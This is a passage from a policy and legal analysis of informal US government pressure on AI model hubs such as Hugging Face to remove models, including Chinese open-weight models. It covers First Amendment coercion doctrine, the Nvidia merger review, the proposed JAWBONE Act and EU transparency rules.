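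The Chinese government may itself restrict foreign access to some Chinese open-weight models. Chinese authorities met leading technology companies in June and July to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). They could stop a developer from publishing new weights, which no request to an American hub could do.

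### Whether an advisory alone could be coercion

The September advisory would almost certainly survive a First Amendment challenge under the test from the NRA's case. The three agencies made no requests or threats to hubs, and they gave American developers technical advice they were free to ignore.

The advisory that officials shelved in 2025 is a harder example. If the NSA had published it and told companies that Chinese models were too dangerous to host, the advisory alone would probably have been persuasion, even if every hub in the country had followed it. The agency doesn't regulate Hugging Face, and officials may lawfully issue a public warning with reasons. The federal pornography commission went further by writing to companies like 7-Eleven individually, and it still won in court because it had threatened no sanction.

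The Supreme Court also requires judges to read a communication in context, so the same text could be coercive in different circumstances. If a Justice Department official phoned Hugging Face the next day to ask what it planned to do about the advisory, and mentioned the company's pending merger, the advisory would start to look like part of a threat. Hugging Face might also remember that the government had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026 after a dispute over military uses. But a plaintiff would still need to point to something officials did that a reasonable company would take as a threat, because a hub's general nervousness about the administration would not be enough.

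Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over alleged theft, but he did not threaten the Americans who host their models. A hub might fear that sanctions on Moonshot would make hosting Kimi K3 risky, but a warning that the government may enforce the law against someone else is weak evidence that it plans to suppress the speech of the hub or its users.

Warning letters from financial regulators, which *Regulate, Don't Ban* lists among the ideas officials floated, would be legally riskier. A bank needs its regulator's approval for much of what it does, and Maria Vullo sent her mildly worded letters about the "reputational risks" of the NRA to companies she supervised. A bank regulator who wrote similar letters about the risks of lending to hosts of Chinese models would be repeating much of her approach. A plaintiff would still have to show that the regulator wanted to suppress speech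 and was not just worried about insecure software in banks.

### The review of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia confirmed on September 3, 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). The deal depends on regulatory approval, and *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (Tech.eu, 2026) reports that the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027.

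American law requires companies to notify the government of a merger this large and to wait while officials review it. The government can extend the wait by demanding documents, and it can sue to stop a merger that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Reuters based its account on two people familiar with the matter, and CNBC separately confirmed that an inquiry existed, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026).

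This is a proper question for competition officials because Nvidia sells most of the chips used for advanced AI and could design Hugging Face, the largest model hub, to favour its own hardware and software. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other cloud and chip companies.

But the review also gives the government leverage over what Hugging Face hosts. An official would not need to threaten a lawsuit, because a long list of further questions could delay the deal for months. A hint that the administration would be more comfortable with the deal if Hugging Face carried fewer Chinese models might be enough. Hugging Face's owners have billions of dollars at stake in the sale and very little in any single model. Removing Qwen would hurt them far more than removing most other models, because so many users build on it, so an official might do better to ask for something smaller, such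 as a warning label or a lower ranking.

There is no evidence that anyone has used the merger review in this way. The reported questions concern competition, and nothing public connects them with Chinese models. If an official did link the review to those models, the companies could bring a stronger coercion claim than any advisory would give them, since an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. But they might not want to sue the department that was deciding on their merger.

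Nvidia has further reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. The Commerce Department decides which Nvidia chips may go to China. On November 16 the department also issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Reports of smuggled Nvidia chips have increased the pressure on the administration to act. Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, an official who wants a model removed will be able to approach a parent company that needs far more from the government than Hugging Face ever did on its own.

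To impose a formal condition on the merger, the Justice Department would normally file a proposed settlement in court, publish it and invite comments. People who use Chinese models could then read the condition and object before a judge approved it. They would not have that chance if Hugging Face quietly changed its catalogue and the department closed its inquiry without explanation.

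## How the cases compare on coercion, accountability and safety

The table sets out the main cases of pressure on online hosts since 2010. It includes Civitai for comparison, although there is no sign that an official asked for that ban.

| Case | Who applied the pressure | Power behind it | What the host removed or changed | Did the public see the request? | Legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
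| WikiLeaks at Amazon, 2010 | Senator Lieberman's staff | None over hosting | Stopped hosting the site | No, but Lieberman announced the contact afterwards | None known |
| WikiLeaks at Tableau, 2010 | Lieberman | None over Tableau | Charts | Yes | None known |
| European police referrals, since 2010 | Police units | None if a platform declines a referral | Most of the flagged items | Rarely | No order to challenge |
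| Tornado Cash at GitHub, 2022 | US Treasury | Fines for breaching sanctions | Code and developers' accounts, partly restored later | Sanctions were public; no known request to GitHub | Users defeated the sanctions in court |
| Immigration trackers at Apple and Facebook, 2025 | Attorney General Bondi and Secretary Noem | Federal prosecution | Three apps and a group | No, but officials boasted afterwards | Preliminary injunction in May 2026 covering one app and the group; the government agreed in November to make it permanent |
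| Models of real people at Civitai, 2025 | Payment companies | Card processing | At least 50,000 models | Civitai announced the reason | None known |
| Hugging Face's terms, 2025 | Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Fine of up to A$49.5 million | A new duty for uploaders | No, but eSafety announced the result | None known |
| Spaces at Hugging Face, 2026 | Senator Hassan | None | No known change | Yes | None known |
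| Chinese open-weight models, 2025–2026 | Several US agencies and officials | Trade and sanctions powers over developers | No known removal from a hub | Warnings were public; no known request to a hub | None known over hosting |

### Which pressure worked

Officials didn't need much power to get results. Lieberman had none over Amazon or Tableau, and both dropped WikiLeaks material within about a day of hearing from him. The Biden White House had far more power, yet the evidence in *Murthy* showed that platforms sometimes replied that a post it had flagged broke no rule.

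The successful requests usually concerned something that the host's own rules arguably covered. Citing a rule gives the company a public reason for the removal and spares it from admitting that it gave way. The rule may fit only very loosely, as when Apple applied a ban on "mean-spirited content" to a video archive. So a host's ability to cite a rule doesn't show that it would have removed the material without the official's request.

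Most of the successful requests also named something that the company could delete in minutes and would hardly miss. But Hassan asked how Hugging Face polices all its Spaces, and American officials warned about Chinese models in general. These two cases are poor examples of failed pressure, because nobody is known to have asked for a particular takedown. If an official asked Hugging Face to delete one obscure Space or one little-used Chinese model, the company would probably agree.

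Nobody can calculate an overall success rate for informal pressure, because hosts seldom disclose whether they complied. The European police figures are the main exception, since officers count their referrals, but those referrals concern terrorist propaganda, which most platforms want to remove anyway.

Even when a host acts, people may still be able to get the material, as WikiLeaks' mirrors and the copies of Civitai's models showed. Pressure did more lasting damage when it cut off something that supporters couldn't copy, such as WikiLeaks' card payments.

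Platforms did not always restore what they had removed after the pressure ended. GitHub restored Tornado Cash's code soon after the Treasury said that Americans could publish it, but Apple had not restored Eyes Up six months after the injunction.

### Three messages about one model

Suppose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examines an altered model on Hugging Face and finds that it is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks. The Justice Department is still reviewing Hugging Face's sale to Nvidia. A CAISI official could send the company any of these messages:

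- "In 100 attempts, this model wrote a working attack 38 times. We attach our method and results."
- "We think this model breaks your rule against content designed to gain unauthorized access to systems. Please remove it."
- "Please remove this model. It would be good to have this settled before the Justice Department finishes with your merger."

Here is how the courts' four coercion factors apply:

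| Factor | Test result | Request under the hub's terms | Request that mentions the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Factual | Polite | Polite, with a hint |
| Authority over the hub | None | None | None at CAISI, but another department is reviewing the merger |
| How the hub would probably take it | As information | As a request, perhaps a worrying one | As a threat |
| Adverse consequences | None mentioned | None mentioned | A harder merger review |

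Sharing the test result with the hub is lawful whether or not weights are speech, because the official has supplied a fact and left the decision to the hub. In *Shut Your App* (2026), the record of an October 2025 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, complained that the Biden administration had "volun-told" AI developers to let a government institute test their products for harmful speech. His complaint was fair if developers felt unable to refuse. But the official in this example tested a public file, which requires no one's cooperation.

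The request under the hub's terms is harder to judge. Even if weights are speech, it is probably lawful because it carries no threat. But the official couldn't rely on the exception in *Bantam Books* for helping a distributor obey a valid law, since Hugging Face's content policy is only a contract. At the hearing, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, defended this kind of contact, arguing that persuading companies to enforce their own moderation policies differs from threatening them with retaliation.

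Hugging Face would know about the merger review even if the official never mentioned it. A disclaimer might help, but it would have to cover the agencies the company fears. Volokh points out that when the cybersecurity agency CISA promised social media companies that it would not retaliate, it did not address their more likely fear, that a stronger part of the government would. A CAISI official would need to promise that the Justice Department would ignore Hugging Face's answer, and may not have the authority to do so.

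If weights are not speech, the official may ask the hub to remove the file without any First Amendment concern. The uploader's description and source code on the same page have a much better claim to protection, so a careful official would ask the hub to remove only the weights.

The request that mentions the merger would very likely be coercive if weights are speech. CAISI doesn't decide on mergers, but a court let the case against the Staten Island borough president proceed even though he didn't control billboards. Cantwell told the hearing that threats over content were especially troubling when the target had a merger pending before the official's agency.

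The government's best defence would be that it objected to what the model does, not to anything the uploader wanted to say. No court has decided how that argument applies to model weights. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it made a veiled threat, without a hearing or published reasons, when it could have sent the test result.

If weights are not speech, the uploader would probably have no First Amendment claim over the file, even with a copy of the message. Hugging Face could argue that its selection of models is expression under *Moody*. It could also object that merger law concerns competition, which has nothing to do with a single altered model. But it would have to argue against the government while awaiting the government's decision on a $12.9 billion sale.

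### Who has no remedy when the request is secret

If Hugging Face gave in to the merger threat and told the uploader only that the model broke its content policy, the uploader would have no reason to suspect that an official was involved. FIRE, the free speech group that represented Rosado, uses a similar example in Reason's *Two Senators Offer a Bipartisan Solution to Censorship by Proxy* (2026). In it, a Facebook user criticises the tax authority, and an official privately threatens to audit Facebook's executives unless the company deletes the account. The user's rights have been violated, but the user does not know it.

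People who wanted to download the model, or who had built their own work on it, would have even less recourse after *Murthy*.

Delay also helps the officials. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* notes that courts dismiss cases when officials leave office or administrations change. If a plaintiff discovers the request three years later, there may be no official left for a court to restrain.

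Outsiders can ask for government records. EFF, which says it represents ICEBlock's creator, has also filed a freedom of information lawsuit against the agencies that threatened him and similar services. Such a lawsuit is sensible when officials have boasted about a takedown, but it is much less useful to someone who doesn't know which agency made a request, or that any agency did.

### What came of the Senate's hearings

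Speakers at the October 2025 hearing broadly agreed that government pressure was a problem, but agreed less about which administration was to blame. Eric Schmitt, who presided, and Cruz focused on the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies, while Cantwell focused on Brendan Carr, the broadcasting regulator who had threatened broadcasters over Jimmy Kimmel. Cruz had also criticised Carr. At the committee's second hearing, on October 29, Harold Feld of the consumer group Public Knowledge was due to urge Congress to rise above partisan politics and defend free speech from the Trump administration.

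Several senators already had bills. Roll Call's *Can Congress find a path on government jawboning limits* (2025) reports that one by Schmitt would have required agencies' internal watchdogs to report twice a year on contacts with platforms. A bill by Rand Paul would have required agencies to report their employees' communications with social media companies and name employees who broke the bill's rules.

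Paul's bill would have forbidden federal employees to request or encourage the removal of speech, even without a threat, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026). If weights are speech, the bill would therefore have made the CAISI official's polite request under the hub's terms unlawful.

Cruz had promised a bill within weeks of the hearing, and in June 2026 he and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced one. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), targets coercion and leaves room for persuasion. It would let people sue federal agencies and employees, and create a public log of those agencies' and employees' contacts with online services, broadcasters and AI providers. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 10 on September 16, with three Democrats in favour, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce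 panel* (2026).

The bill has unusually wide support outside Congress, from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Tax Reform. The public seems sympathetic too. Calvert (2026), in *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?*, cites a poll for FIRE in which 75% of 1,000 Americans were at least somewhat concerned about federal pressure on social media companies to suppress certain viewpoints. But Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* argues that the bill is unlikely to become law, because it would expose the current administration to many lawsuits. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027.

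### Published logs

The argument for a log is that secrecy causes most of the other problems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Toward a Jawboning Transparency Act* summarises a proposal by Andrew Grossman and Kristin Shapiro that officials should disclose what they tell platforms and other vital intermediaries about protected speech. The Cato Institute, which published the proposal, argues that disclosure would let people take legal action and that officials would be more careful if they expected their requests to become public.

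As introduced, the JAWBONE Act would cover spoken contacts as well as written ones. Each agency would have to report its contacts to a central portal at least every 120 days. A searchable public website would summarise each contact and identify any request, "whether implied or express", to remove or restrict something. For an online service, such requests include asking it to add a label or lower an item in its recommendations. Outsiders would otherwise seldom notice these changes.

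The log may also cover requests about weights that do not count as speech. The bill allows lawsuits only over expression that the First Amendment protects, but its definition of the contacts to be logged also covers "any other information" that an online service distributes. An uploader with no constitutional claim might therefore still learn why a model was removed.

The exceptions are more worrying. The log would leave out classified information, and agencies could redact anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. It would also leave out contacts that are part of a lawful investigation and don't violate the First Amendment. An official who brought up a model during a merger review might decide that the conversation fit this last exception and leave it out. Each agency's inspector general would check such decisions, but only once every two years.

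An agency that logged every request but reported only every 120 days could disclose a request four months after the hub deleted the model, when the model's users may have moved on. Prompt disclosure has a drawback too, because it would show everyone which file the government considers dangerous, and some readers would look for a copy. A short delay would be reasonable while a hub decides what to do, but delay becomes harder to justify once the file is gone and its uploader wants to object.

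### A right to sue

The JAWBONE Act would fill several gaps in current law. People could seek damages from federal agencies and employees, which the Constitution alone rarely allows. They could sue over attempted coercion even if the company refused to comply, and a state's attorney general could sue on behalf of residents. Officials couldn't claim immunity merely by saying they had believed the speech was unprotected.

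The provision most useful to an uploader may be the one on evidence. When the government asks a court to dismiss a case, the judge could first allow up to 30 days of limited evidence-gathering, and extend it once by up to 30 more. An uploader with a suspicious date in the log could ask for the emails between the agency and the hub during that time.

But Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show an injury caused by the defendant. If the emails showed that the hub had already decided to delete the model, the uploader would still lose. The bill also doesn't address the wider doctrine of qualified immunity, under which Vullo avoided damages. Techdirt doubts that the right to sue would do much good, because courts have been so reluctant to let people sue government employees.

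The bill would not deter every official equally, because the government would normally pay any damages awarded against an employee, except for wilful and wanton conduct. This seems a fair compromise for a junior scientist who words an email badly, but it also means that taxpayers would usually pay the damages when an official makes a threat. The bill would not cover a state official like Sheriff Dart or a foreign regulator like eSafety. It might not cover senators either, because it applies to federal agencies and to "an officer or employee of the United States", which courts may not read to include members of Congress.

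Schmitt's COLLUDE Act would instead penalize the platform. It would remove a social media company's Section 230 protection when the company moderates content because of a government request. Roll Call reports an exception for legitimate law enforcement and national security purposes. If courts applied the law to model hubs, an uploader could sue the hub, which holds its emails with the government.

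The drawback is that a hub could be punished for taking good advice. If CAISI sent it a worrying test result, its lawyers might prefer to leave the model up to avoid a lawsuit. The national security exception would help in some cases, but it would also cover many of the requests that uploaders most want to contest. The Knight First Amendment Institute objected that the bill would chill free speech, according to Targeted News Service. CyberScoop's *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (2026) reports that committee Republicans advanced the bill on November 18 while Democrats, who take over the Senate majority in January, boycotted the meeting.

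### Notice to the uploader and the EU's statements of reasons

The JAWBONE Act does not require anyone to tell the uploader about a request, so an uploader would have to search the public website and hope that the summary named the model. It would be simpler for a hub that removed a file after hearing from a public body to tell the uploader which body had asked and what reason that body gave.

The uploader normally has a copy of the file, so notice after removal wouldn't help preserve it. Notice could alert someone under criminal investigation, so a court might need to allow a delay in such cases. Notice to the uploader also wouldn't reach people who had built on the model, but a hub could inform them by replacing the deleted page with a short explanation.

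The statement of reasons required by the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to this. The host must generally provide it by the time the restriction begins, and must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the law or contract term it applied, and the ways to appeal. Platforms above a small size, probably including Hugging Face, must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission.

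The host must also tell the uploader if it acted on a formal notice of illegal content, but an official's phone call may not count as a notice. If the call prompts staff to review a model and they decide it breaks the content policy, the host could describe this as its own investigation. The uploader would then receive a detailed and accurate statement that didn't mention the official.

The statement a host sends to an uploader whose model it has removed may not mention an official's request. European lawmakers could fix this by requiring hosts to say whether any public authority had contacted them about the file. This would be quite powerful combined with an American log, which records what the official asked for but may not identify the uploader. If the statement and the log both identified the file by its hash, the uploader could quickly match them.

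### The case for informal requests

Speed is the best argument for letting an agency informally ask a platform to remove model weights. An agency that discovers that a new model gives real help with a biological weapon can't wait for Congress to act. Nobody can recall released weights, so the number of copies depends on how long the page stays up. If a file is downloaded at a steady rate of 1,000 times a day, removing it after six hours leaves 250 copies, while removing it after 30 days leaves 30,000.

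The agency may also know things that the hub can't. An informant might tell it that a particular group plans to use a particular file. The agency couldn't publish that evidence without endangering the informant, but it could warn the hub, and the hub might welcome the warning.

The agency may also have no law to cite. When the Senate committee considered the JAWBONE Act, Cantwell gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She said the employee could be sued because no federal AI standard would support the request. Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to work with her on it. The committee voted 15 to 13 to reject an amendment that would have taken AI providers out of the log and removed the portal.

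Cantwell probably overstated the legal risk. The bill as introduced forbids coercion, and a plain request is not coercion. But its definition of coercion includes implying "the possibility" of an unfavourable action, so a cautious employee might not write at all. This would be a bad result if the model did explain how to enrich uranium.

The argument from speed applies to fewer models than it seems to. It is strongest for a new file that few people have downloaded and that would be hard to make again. It is weak for most altered copies, because someone else can easily make the same changes. It is also weak for a model like Kimi K3, because the developer had announced the release date in advance and anyone who badly wanted the weights could have started downloading them within minutes of release.

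Secret evidence has a similar limit because hub employees usually can't see it, so they and everyone else have to trust the agency's conclusion. The French police unit that sent mistaken notices to the Internet Archive relied on public web pages, which the archive could check before objecting. If a notice had relied on an intelligence report, nobody outside the government could have found the mistake.

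### The case for formal rules

A formal rule could state in advance which capabilities are too dangerous to publish, how the government tests for them, and who decides. An uploader could test a model before releasing it, and the agency would have to show its evidence and face an appeal. The hub would also know when it could safely refuse to remove a model. GitHub's removal of Tornado Cash's code shows how much a host may delete when the government leaves this unclear.

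Formal rules also make political misuse easier to see. An administration that dislikes a model's answers about the president can't easily write that objection into a safety standard, but an official can raise it in a phone call. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act a Sensible Start for Addressing Coercive Government Censorship* quotes Cruz's criticism of Carr, in which Cruz warned that letting the government punish broadcasters for what they say would "end up bad for conservatives", presumably once their opponents were in power.

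Commercial misuse is just as plausible. A company that sells closed models benefits when a free competitor disappears, and it could pass a safety complaint to a friendly official, who could pass it to the hub. Under a published standard, the company would have to explain why its own models passed the same test.

Formal action can be fast, as the EU's one-hour removal orders and the directive to Anthropic show. Judges can also examine classified evidence in private. The need for speed is therefore a stronger reason to pass a law granting emergency powers before an emergency, with a quick review after each use, than to keep relying on informal phone calls.

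Until such a law exists, though, an agency that insisted on formal rules would have to let people keep downloading the model. The rules could also become outdated quickly, and uploaders would learn to stay just below the limits. A hearing before removal would give archivists time to make copies, as Civitai's users did, while a hearing afterwards would leave a harmless model offline until a decision.

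A formal order does not guarantee good judgement either, since the directive to Anthropic ended up cutting off American users. Officials can also use formal powers to punish opponents, as Anthropic says they did when they labelled it a supply chain risk. But Anthropic had an order it could show a judge, and it won an injunction. If a hub removed a model after a phone call from an official, the uploader would have only the hub's explanation.
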